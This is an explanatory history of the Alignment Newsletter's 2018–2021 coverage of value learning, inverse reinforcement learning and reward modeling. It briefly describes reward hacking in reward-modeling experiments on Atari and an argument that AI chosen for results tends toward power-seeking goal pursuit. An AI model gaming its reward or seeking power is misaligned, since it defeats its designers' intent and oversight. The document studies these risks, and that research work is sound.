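# How the Alignment Newsletter covered value learning and CHAI research, 2018 to 2021

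## The newsletter, its editor and the problem it followed

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how an AI system can find out what people want. A designer cannot write all of that down in advance, because there are too many situations and people often notice that they care about something only when it goes wrong. So the system has to learn it from what people do, from what they approve of, or by asking them. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new alignment research that Rohin Shah edited and mostly wrote, covered work on this problem from April 2018 to July 2022. Shah started it as a PhD student researching value learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley.

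Suppose someone builds a robot to clear the table after dinner and gives it one point for every dish that leaves the table. This rule is a *reward function*, which scores states of the world or actions. Training pushes the robot towards whatever behavior collects the most points. The robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and here the best-scoring policy may well be to sweep everything onto the floor. The builder can add penalties for breaking plates and throwing out the leftovers, but will still have forgotten something. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy, while *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from observed behavior and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A robot that watches its owner carry the glasses one at a time and reach around a half-finished jigsaw can infer, without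 being told, that intact glasses and the jigsaw both matter.

The owner also drops a fork now and then. If the robot takes everything the owner does as deliberate, it will conclude that some forks belong on the floor. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Shah, described the bind. The simplest method assumes that people share one goal and pursue it optimally, which they don't. A programmer could instead build in the exact ways in which people fall short, except that nobody knows those either. Other researchers were more hopeful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, starts from the intuition that learning other people's intentions can't be that hard, since most humans manage it. Machine learning had already picked up fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled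 examples. (Photographs of cats are much easier to label correctly than human intentions, though, so the comparison only goes so far.)

Economists know a version of the same problem. A person who hires someone would like a complete contract, one that specifies the best behavior in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, so people sign incomplete contracts and rely on a common-sense understanding of what society will and will not sanction to fill the gaps. In the highlights of *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, Shah (2018) summarized a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which argued that a reward function is incomplete in the same way. On this view, misalignment comes from the difference between the behavior the reward function implies and what the designer wants, and an AI system will have to learn the common sense that fills the gaps for humans. Shah was excited by the link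 to an existing field. He returned to the underlying problem a year later in AN #57, *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* ("AN" plus a number is the usual way to cite an issue), where he compared advanced AI with traffic lights. Nobody can formally specify what people want from advanced AI, but Shah guessed that engineers can formally specify the safety constraints for traffic lights, where mistakes can also be extremely costly.

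### Shah and CHAI

CHAI is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 and led it throughout the newsletter's run. CHAI was still young when the Alignment Newsletter began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that Andrew Critch, who had helped launch the center, had just become its first research scientist.

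Shah was new as well. He started his PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. At CHAI he worked with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*. By his own later count, he had spent about a year and a half in AI safety by the spring of 2019, so he had been in the field for roughly half a year when the first issue came out. His opinions from 2018 are therefore those of someone still learning the field. He joined DeepMind between December 2020, when Filan introduced him as a graduate student who would soon be a research scientist there, and May 2021, by which time the newsletter carried a notice that its views were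 his own and not DeepMind's.

The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that the members take turns collecting and sending round new papers. Shah already had a system for this, so he volunteered to do it every week, and added short summaries with advice on who should read what. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) describes a little under two months of these internal emails, during which he worked out the format. By the fourth email, he had realized he could not summarize every link. The first public issue went out on April 9, 2018, to Shah and one test recipient.

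### How an issue worked

Issues opened with highlights, the few items Shah most wanted people to read. The rest was sorted by topic, with technical alignment work first, under a dozen or so changing subheadings, followed by near-term concerns, policy, AI capabilities and news. Entries gave a paper or blog post's title and authors, a summary, and often a separate opinion, though many early entries were only links. In the early issues, the opinions were labeled "My opinion". Once other people were writing too, each summary and opinion carried its writer's name.

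Shah kept all the summaries in a spreadsheet that he had built for his own use before the first public issue, and a script generated each email from it. In the *One Year Retrospective* he asked readers to think of him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet who "incidentally also sends out a changelog" every week. He used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had once thought of a paper. Readers can also use it to trace how his judgment changed.

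In AN #149 (May 2021), Shah explained how he separated summary from opinion. A summary contained things that the authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if a claim was central to the piece, he kept it and typically noted his disagreement in the opinion. Authors often got a chance to comment on both before publication. The summaries are thus a fair but selective guide to what a paper's authors meant.

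Work on value learning had its own section in this scheme, though its name changed over the first few weeks. The second issue called it "Reward learning theory". AN #3, of April 23, 2018, called it "Reward learning", and Shah's only summary there described a system in which a person and a trained AI steer a simulated lunar lander together and do better than either alone. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, dated May 14, used neither this heading nor the later one, "Learning human intent", which was in use by early June. The first entry under the new heading that month was a paper on learning from expert demonstrations. AN #57 still used the heading in 2019.

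### Readers, hours and contributors

The second issue had 141 subscribers. The policy researcher Miles Brundage recommended the newsletter on Twitter in July 2018, which brought in about a hundred more in a week, and by April 2019 there were 889. That was puzzling because Shah estimated that there were only 100 to 200 technical and policy researchers in AI safety, so even if most of them had signed up, they would account for only a minority of subscribers. He picked 25 subscribers at random to see who they were. He had met eight and heard of two more. Another six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find five others. He concluded that he couldn't tell why most of the strangers were reading.

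Each issue took about 15 hours of his time in 2019. Over the first year that came to 700 or 800 hours, and he thought he would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of them on reading and summarizing. Those extra hours alone were comparable to all the time he had put into two of his own research projects on value learning, including writing and talks. He was unsure whether the newsletter was worth it. Readers thanked him, but apart from one colleague at CHAI, they commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks.

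Two people joined in the autumn of 2018: Richard Ngo, who wrote on a variety of topics, and Dan Hendrycks, who covered robustness and uncertainty. The newsletter still came out only every two weeks during the summer of 2019, and in August Shah called for contributors. By late September it had eight active summarizers, all with the option of being paid, and a formal application process, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt took over as publisher, and weekly issues resumed.

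Shah reported 2,443 subscribers in his second retrospective, in April 2021. About 39 percent of them opened a typical issue, down from just over half in 2019, though the number of opens had roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950. Nine other people could in theory contribute by then, but more than half had stopped and the rest wrote only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the content. He didn't consider this a failure of recruitment, because the new people had done what he hoped and he had decided not to look for replacements. The 66 respondents to a survey that spring gave the newsletter an average overall rating of 4.47 out of 5. They most often said they valued its help in keeping up with the field.

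Growth slowed after that. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page lists a little over 2,600 subscribers as of May 2022, and by then no issue had appeared for months. Shah returned with AN #172, which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022) dates to July 5. He explained in that issue that he had been very busy and "also a bit tired of writing it". He meant to continue but would not promise a weekly schedule. One more issue followed, on recent language models from DeepMind. Robert Miles recorded the audio version, as he had for the others, and it came out on July 21. Shah's index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends with that issue, AN #173.

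### Whose judgment it records

Between the two retrospectives, the newsletter changed from a survey of the field into something closer to one person's view of it. Shah described the change in 2021. Early on, he had tried to cover most of the good work in a small set of subfields that seemed relevant to alignment, especially reward learning. As he learned more, he became interested in too many subfields to keep up with, and relied more on quick judgments of how exciting a paper was likely to be. He summarized fewer pieces, but at greater length. He wrote fewer of what he called "advertisements", which tell readers what a paper found so that they can decide whether to read it, and more "explanations", which teach the key ideas so that readers don't need to read the paper. A few subjects got a whole issue, including assistance games, in which a machine helps a person while uncertain what that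 person wants.

He also said that he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set. His views had settled shortly after the first retrospective. He still stood by a conversation he had recorded in August 2019, but doubted that at the time he would have endorsed one from a year earlier.

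The newsletter is therefore good evidence of what one well-read researcher thought, and when, but weaker evidence of what the field thought, especially in later years. Its 2018 coverage of reward learning includes fairly close to all the good work Shah could find, while its 2021 coverage is a selection. A drop in entries on learning from human feedback would not show that researchers, or even Shah, had lost interest in it. Shah used this topic to illustrate his policy on highlights. A paper of practical tips for getting such learning to work could be very important and still not be highlighted, because most alignment researchers would have no use for it.

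Even as a record of Shah's own opinions, the newsletter has gaps. From the beginning he kept strong criticism of particular papers out of the public version and put it in a private edition for CHAI. He explained in the *One Year Retrospective* that he didn't want to alienate people, and that about nine times in ten he expected a talk with the authors to improve his view of work he disliked. So a lukewarm opinion in the newsletter may reflect a much more negative one. Shah also thought the opinions were valuable because they came from someone who had not done the work, and he saw no easy way to provide that for his own papers. In AN #149 he summarized a value learning paper he had coauthored, disclosed that he was a coauthor, and gave no opinion.

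Some areas hardly appear. Shah admitted that he often skipped good work in agent foundations (the mathematical study of how idealized agents should reason and decide) because he found it hard to understand. The spreadsheet also did not cover work from before 2018.

Shah worried about his influence. In 2019 he wrote that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there, then grow more confident in it when they saw that everyone else held it too. He thought the risk was small for any single idea, because each issue contained so much and people forget quickly, but larger for ideas he repeated often, such as his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had popularized a picture of the danger in which a superintelligent system single-mindedly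 pursues a goal that its designers got slightly wrong. Shah was reassured that the paradigm still seemed quite prevalent among researchers. By then he had argued against parts of it at length in the Value Learning sequence, a series of posts that he edited from late 2018.

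## Inferring a person's whole values from behavior

Shah put together the *Value Learning* sequence for the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post and discuss their work. Its three parts came out between late 2018 and February 3, 2019. Part one, "Ambitious Value Learning", is about whether an AI system could learn everything a person cares about by studying that person's behavior. Part two, "Goals vs Utility Functions", returns to the reasons for wanting a system that can do this. Part three covers narrow value learning, where the system only has to learn what someone wants within a limited domain or task.

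Most of the arguments in part one come from other people. Shah reposted essays by Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, with a note at the top of each explaining where it fitted. He wrote most of the other two parts himself. He told a commenter on the first reposted essay that the sequence would argue that the idea was both hard to achieve and probably the wrong target.

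The newsletter gave the sequence its own heading beginning with AN #31, on November 5, 2018, and Shah asked readers to treat everything under it as a highlight. He summarized the first few posts there without adding an opinion. When the last post came out, he recommended reading the sequence in full, because the overall argument had probably been hard to follow in installments over three months.

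### What the system would have to learn

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah defined the idea as learning a utility function from human behavior for an AI system to maximize. (A utility function is like a reward function, but it scores whole outcomes or histories.) The function has to capture what people care about well enough that a far more capable system could maximize it and make the world better than people could have on their own. Much existing work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aimed only to match human performance on a task.

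Shah made the problem as easy as he could by assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data. The data could include what a person does when placed in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far. These assumptions remove the risks of acting on a half-learned utility function or learning one that stops working when the world changes, so if the idea still fails, better engineering won't fix it.

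Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the forum, thought there was a problem even in this setting. People who live through different experiences become different people with different values, so watching someone across many simulated lives might never produce one consistent utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believed this had reason to give up on every plan in which an AI maximizes a utility function, not just this one. Dai then suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learning their values from those preferred lives. Shah liked this better than most proposals but pointed out that it assumes anything people do could be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go.

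The definition also assumes that the AI will maximize some explicit utility function. Shah made this assumption "by fiat" and mentioned the usual reasons for it, including a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about rational choice. Part two of the sequence returns to those reasons.

### Why an accurate model of a person is not enough

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a version of the same problem that he called the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

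The obvious method is to assume that the person acts optimally and look for a utility function that their actions maximize. If an amateur chess player keeps losing the queen by move twelve, this assumption implies that the player wanted to lose it, and an AI that maximizes the inferred utility function will lose it too. The method therefore reproduces the person's behavior, including the mistakes. To play better than the amateur, the AI needs a model of human error that identifies which moves were mistakes. Everything the AI adds beyond imitation comes from this model, which Christiano says "isn't an afterthought".

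Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. That doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of the amateur predicts the lost queen without indicating that it was a blunder. The error models in use were also very simple. Most assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions, whereas human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Christiano thought simple models could work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. He still called observing people, inferring their preferences and helping them a particularly promising angle on AI safety, and wanted more research on modeling mistakes.

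### One commute, four explanations

Perhaps a system could learn the mistakes and the values together. Armstrong showed that behavior alone cannot separate them. He split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π completely knows only that

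p(R) = π

and many different pairs of p and R satisfy this equation.

Suppose a commuter can drive to work on a 20-minute road or a 30-minute road and always takes the slower one. At least four explanations fit this choice.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for the long road | Reward for the short road | What an AI maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commuter likes the long road | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Take the long road |
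| The commuter is anti-rational | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Take the short road |
| The commuter wants nothing | Takes the long road whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Have no preference |
| The commuter is a creature of habit who wants a short trip | Repeats the familiar route | −30 | −20 | Take the short road and save ten minutes |

Most people would find the last explanation plausible, and perhaps the first. But all four predict the same drive every morning, so another ten years of watching would not show which is right. The anti-rational explanation happens to lead to good advice here, but for a bad reason. If the same commuter always brakes for pedestrians, an AI that assumes an anti-rational planner will conclude that the commuter wants to hit them.

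Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They then borrowed a result about *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward a policy actually gets. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. They compared this with David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot by itself settle how they ought to be.

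Choosing the simplest explanation of the commuter's behavior doesn't reliably reveal what the commuter wants. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the commuter can be run to produce the commuter's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation that the commuter wants nothing comes very close to this minimum, because it consists of only the policy, a short instruction to follow it whatever the reward, and a reward of zero. The explanation that the commuter likes the long road for its own sake is nearly as short.

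The sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favor the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish a sensible planner and reward from their exact opposites, because reversing both adds only two minus signs.

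One weakness in the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and Mindermann and Armstrong did not prove that the sensible explanation is longer. They conjectured it, partly because people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Shah noted that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the methods that machine learning uses to favor simple models, but he still took it as a sign that those methods would fail too.

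Some readers thought a little common sense would solve the problem. One commenter described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed enough to rule out the anti-rational explanation. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward function is easy to rule out, but said so many remain that adding enough examples amounts to writing the right reward function by hand. He also said he wanted to make IRL work and had a research agenda for doing so.

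People do infer what others want every day. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get these from observation alone. In the Future of Life Institute interview of December 2018, Shah guessed that these assumptions come from people using their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's planner. That stand-in should work less well for someone from another culture, which fits his observation that people in the United States often struggled to understand how Indians see family expectations. The result therefore leaves room for learning values with the help of assumptions about people, provided those assumptions are right.

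### When the assumptions are wrong

Models of human behavior will usually be at least slightly wrong. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is not among the hypotheses it includes. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates the problem by fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from, so it may predict well nearby and be badly wrong elsewhere, and more data from the same stretch won't fix this. Estimates of values are more prone to this kind of error than most estimates, because nobody can observe values directly to check them.

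Steinhardt and Evans applied the point to IRL. For example, someone might walk to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes that this person knew the opening hours, it will infer that the person likes walking, not that they want coffee.

Their most detailed example is a simulation of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings a reward of unknown size, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. A fully rational Alice would do the work on day one or never, but this Alice waits until the last day, as people do. By day six, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the model treats her behavior as noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second model, which allows for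 the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Better prediction may not expose this kind of mistake. Someone might do a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that they enjoy boredom would predict their behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but small errors elsewhere might bring it below 99, and training would then favor the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that richer data would reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. They found it reasonable but not fully reassuring, because in language modeling, systems that didn't model grammatical structure had predicted text better than systems built around it.

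A later commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that a capable AI would notice that a straight line fits badly and try a curve, as any scientist would. This is a good answer when the error eventually shows up in predictions, as it does for the line. It is less convincing for another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and wishes he weren't can both predict every cigarette, which is the same problem as with the commuter.

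More recent theory supports the concern. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when real behavior departs only very slightly from the assumed human model.

### Three experiments

Shah had tested the idea of learning biases himself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), which he wrote with Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, was his first research after joining CHAI. The team simulated people moving around small grid worlds with rewards on some squares. Each simulated person had one of five biases: two kinds of excessive preference for the present, overconfidence that their actions would succeed, underconfidence, and a failure to look far ahead. A neural network had to learn how these people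 planned while the system inferred the rewards. To score each inferred reward function, the team had a perfect planner maximize it and measured how much of the true reward this earned.

Shah told Filan that the results depended on what the system could assume. When it assumed only that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, it scored about zero on average, no better than a randomly chosen reward function, as expected from Armstrong's argument. The team then tried two ways around this. In one, they trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adjust to the biased behavior, which in effect assumes that people are nearly rational. In the other, they gave the system the true rewards for half of the tasks so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest.

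Both versions did slightly better than treating the person as perfectly or noisily rational, but only when those models also had to use a neural network. The network planned imprecisely and introduced large errors, so anyone willing to assume noisy rationality could do better without it. Shah had expected the known rewards to help a great deal, and was surprised that they beat the near-rational assumption only slightly on average. He had told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that the results were not great and leaned towards the negative. The results also came from simulated people whose biases the researchers had chosen, and real biases are probably harder to learn.

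In AN #42, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (January 2019), Shah summarized a study by Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues. It compared assumed and learned human models in a driving task, where a robot car shared the road with a human driver. One algorithm assumed that the driver was roughly maximizing some reward, inferred the reward, and planned around it. Another trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. A third learned what the robot should do without modeling the driver separately, and did not work at all. The assumed model needed much less data than the learned model and performed better when conditions changed. The learned model performed better once there was enough data, and far better when the driver seriously violated the assumptions.

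Shah warned against reading too much into that failure, since the third algorithm had to learn how the cars would move, while the first two already knew exactly. He thought the other results fit a wider pattern, in which the first powerful AI systems would have separate, designed parts and systems trained as a single whole would replace them as data and computing power grew. The study is less encouraging for value learning than it may look, because the learned model was best at predicting what a driver would do, which is enough to avoid a collision but does not show what the driver wants.

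In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated many kinds of irrational people by altering the equation that a perfect planner solves, then measured how much a robot could learn about the reward by watching them. A robot with the right model of a person's bias could learn more than it would from a perfectly rational person. But if it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess.

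A person's mistakes can help reveal their values. A perfectly rational commuter who dislikes driving takes the 20-minute road whether a saved minute is worth a lot or a little, so the choice reveals only which road is better. If a commuter makes more mistakes when less is at stake, the number of mistakes also reveals how much the time matters. Irrationality is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but it is hard to model correctly, and Shah's own experiment had barely managed to do so in a grid world.

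### Does a superintelligent AI need a utility function?

All of this matters more if somebody has to write down a utility function, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem seems to imply. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent, in a precise sense, acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An agent without coherent preferences can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. People had concluded that a superintelligent AI must be pursuing a goal, because it would not make such mistakes, and that the goal needed to be the right one.

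Shah answered in his part two post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible behavior passes this test. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent follows it and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximizer, yet nobody would expect it to gather resources or fight being switched off. The example of the commuter who likes the long road for its own sake uses the same construction. The theorem therefore can't show that an AI will pursue goals in the dangerous sense without a further argument about what kind of AI people will build.

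A commenter on the sequence argued that most behaviors not directed at a goal would need a lookup table larger than the physical universe, so no real machine could carry them out. Shah pointed out that a very small machine could control a twitching robot, but he accepted the broader point as far as it concerned economic efficiency, which he discussed in his next post.

The strongest reply is about plans rather than preferences. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about an AI that only answers questions, one speaker considers asking it for a plan to cure cancer. Nearly all of the enormous number of possible plans fail. Most of those that work, he argues, involve something that pursues goals and seeks power, because getting things done takes power, and most ways of seeking power are hostile to human values. If so, people who select an AI for results will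 tend to get one that pursues goals, whether or not they wrote down a utility function. This is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than the theorem, because it concerns which plans succeed. But it is an empirical claim that could be false, and Shah's criticism of the theorem still holds.

### What Shah still believed in 2020

Shah had entered the field intending to find the correct utility function and have an AI maximize it. In December 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that he was fairly confident this was the wrong plan. One of his reasons, unrelated to bias, was that people's values suit the world they know, and he did not trust them to extend to a very different one. For example, if people could copy themselves as software and each copy got a vote, one person could decide every election by making millions of copies. He preferred an AI that does what people want now and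 adapts as they change their minds. By the sixth year of his PhD, Shah was working on ways to specify good behavior other than reward functions.

Two years after the Future of Life Institute interview, Shah revisited the reasoning behind the bias paper with Filan. The argument had been that a superintelligent system would look like a utility maximizer, so people had to give it the right utility function. They would need inverse reinforcement learning to do that, and would therefore have to deal with human bias. Shah said he "wouldn't agree with this now". He still thought a helpful AI would have to infer preferences and allow for bias at some point, but it would also read, ask questions and check its plans with people. When Filan suggested that learning from demonstrations might make up a fifth of what such a system did, Shah said he had imagined much less.

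In his *AI Alignment 2018–19 Review*, from January 2020, Shah repeated that separating values from mistakes seems very hard and that a wrong human model can do a lot of damage, but he also gave some reasons for optimism about value learning. A utility function might only need to be adequate for people's purposes, not a perfect record of everything they value. An AI could also stay uncertain about the utility function and update its beliefs as it watches people, so that nobody has to get everything right in advance. Over time it would come closer to what people want, provided its designers had specified everything else correctly, which Shah did not take for granted.

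## Learning single tasks from human feedback

Narrow value learning leaves most of a person's values aside. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano described two extremes of what people mean by an AI that learns what they want. At the ambitious extreme, the AI learns someone's preferences about the very long term, well enough to rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared tomorrow. At the narrow extreme, it learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano concluded that researchers had been too quick to dismiss the narrow kind as irrelevant to controlling superintelligent systems. People with good AI assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals could turn out to be all they need.

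In *What is narrow value learning?*, from part three of his sequence, Shah used the term more loosely, for any method that produces the behavior people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. The simplest such method is imitation, in which the system copies a person doing the task. A reader pointed out that imitation would not count under Christiano's definition, because the system never learns what the person is trying to achieve. Shah agreed the definitions differed, but felt both pointed at the same thing.

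### Reward modeling

Reward modeling fits either definition. Applied to the robot that clears the dinner table, it goes like this:

1. The robot tries clearing the table in various ways, and its owner watches two short clips.
2. The owner says which clip is better, and the computer records the choice.
3. Training adjusts a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores agree with the choices recorded so far.
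4. Reinforcement learning trains the robot's policy to score well on the reward model.
5. The new policy produces new clips, and the process starts again.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If r1 and r2 are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips, the usual rule is

P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Reward modeling later became standard for language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the foundation of RLHF. If clip 1 has a total of 2 and clip 2 has a total of 1, the chance that the person picks clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer. Equal totals give 50 percent, and a difference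 of 3 gives about 95 percent for the clip with the higher total.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the owner picks clip 1 in this example, training changes the scores only a little, because the model already gave that choice a probability of 73 percent. If the owner picks clip 2, training pushes the two totals in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as hard.

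The rule is a simple human model, which assumes that people usually pick the better clip and make most of their mistakes when the two are close in quality. An owner who is always impressed by speed and doesn't notice the chipped plates breaks this assumption, and the reward model will then reward speed as if the owner valued it.

In November 2018, *Alignment Newsletter* #33 highlighted a paper by Borja Ibarz and colleagues that combined reward modeling with imitation on Atari games. They started with a policy that copied expert players, then trained it together with a reward model, using both the expert games and people's choices between clips. The policy had no access to the game's score. In seven of the nine games, it beat a system that only imitated the experts, and in two it was better than human players.

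Good demonstrations helped a lot because they contain so much information about how to play. Poor ones hurt performance, as in the racing game Enduro, because the algorithm treated them as good and let them override the more accurate information from people's choices. Shah was somewhat surprised that the researchers had given demonstrations priority, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing. He suggested using the demonstrations as much as possible but following people's choices whenever the two conflicted.

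Ibarz and colleagues also showed why the loop has to repeat. If they stopped training the reward model while the policy kept learning, the policy could find ways to score highly without playing well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. As the policy improves, it reaches situations in which nobody has yet compared any clips, so the reward model's scores there are unreliable.

### DeepMind's plan and Shah's doubts

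A week later, the newsletter highlighted the DeepMind agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed to build far more capable systems in this way. The agenda assumes that a system can learn what a user intends, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues noted that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but they thought the assumption holds if the user also wants an explanation.

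Users who judge results also don't have to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions led to a good or bad outcome. For example, people who only judge finished games of Go don't need to know which moves are good, as they would if they were demonstrating a game, because they can leave that to the learning algorithm.

Leike and colleagues argued that a suitable reward function must exist if acceptable behavior is possible. Such a function could reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves well. Shah used a similar construction to show that a twitching robot maximizes some utility function, and this one has the same limitation. It proves that the right reward function exists but gives no reason to think that a system will learn it from a person's feedback. Leike and colleagues did not claim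 that it would. They presented the agenda as research questions and left aside the problem of whose preferences a system should follow.

For results too complex for a person to judge alone, the agenda proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which simpler systems trained by reward modeling help the person judge. For example, reading and rating hundreds of computer-written fantasy novels would be very expensive. But a person could first train systems to summarize plots and to assess the prose and the characters, then rely on those systems when rating the novels.

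In *Alignment Newsletter* #34, Shah saw the proposal as a specific kind of narrow value learning, because it learns reward functions for particular tasks rather than one true human utility function. He thought it was less recursive than its name suggested, because summarizing a plot is a different kind of task from writing a novel. He also couldn't see how it would work for slow tasks such as teaching math to children, where a system would need days or months to produce a single result to judge. These points made him "a bit less optimistic", though he looked forward to work that would prove him wrong.

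Shah also had doubts about using reward functions. Leike and colleagues considered it an advantage that reward modeling separates what to do from how to do it. Shah agreed that a goal might be easier to inspect than a policy, and that reward modeling could directly use any progress in reinforcement learning. But it requires expressing the goal as a reward function, and he found reward functions very unintuitive for people to work with. If people could someday give systems instructions in ordinary language, he suspected he would not want a machine to translate those instructions into a reward function and maximize it.

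### What else counts as evidence

Comparing clips is only one way to learn what someone wants from a task. Researchers had also tried demonstrations, corrections, rankings and instructions, usually with a separate algorithm for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought these together. Shah covered their paper in AN #89, in 2020. They treated everything a person does in front of the robot as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behavior by the robot. The chance of a choice then depends on the reward of that behavior:

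P(choice) = exp(reward of the choice) / (sum of exp(reward) over all the options)

When the options are two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry rule again. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated. Suppose the robot reaches across the half-finished jigsaw and the robot's owner pushes its arm away. The owner could have done nothing instead, so the push is evidence that going around the jigsaw has a higher reward than going through it. Switching the robot off is also a choice, between the robot standing still and whatever it was about to do.

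This lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback in one calculation, but the robot also needs to know what options the person had. An owner who does nothing while the arm crosses the jigsaw gives the robot some information about the jigsaw only if they are watching. If the robot assumes that an owner in the next room is watching, it will learn that the owner doesn't mind, which is the familiar problem of a wrong human model.

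Shah's own work went further and used evidence that people had not meant to give. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which he wrote with four colleagues, starts from the observation that a robot usually enters a place where people have already been acting. In a later interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah asked listeners to imagine an AI system that understands physics but has never encountered humans. It arrives on Earth and finds liquids in glasses and fragile vases on tables. A small push would break a vase beyond repair, yet the vases are intact, so somebody probably wants them that way.

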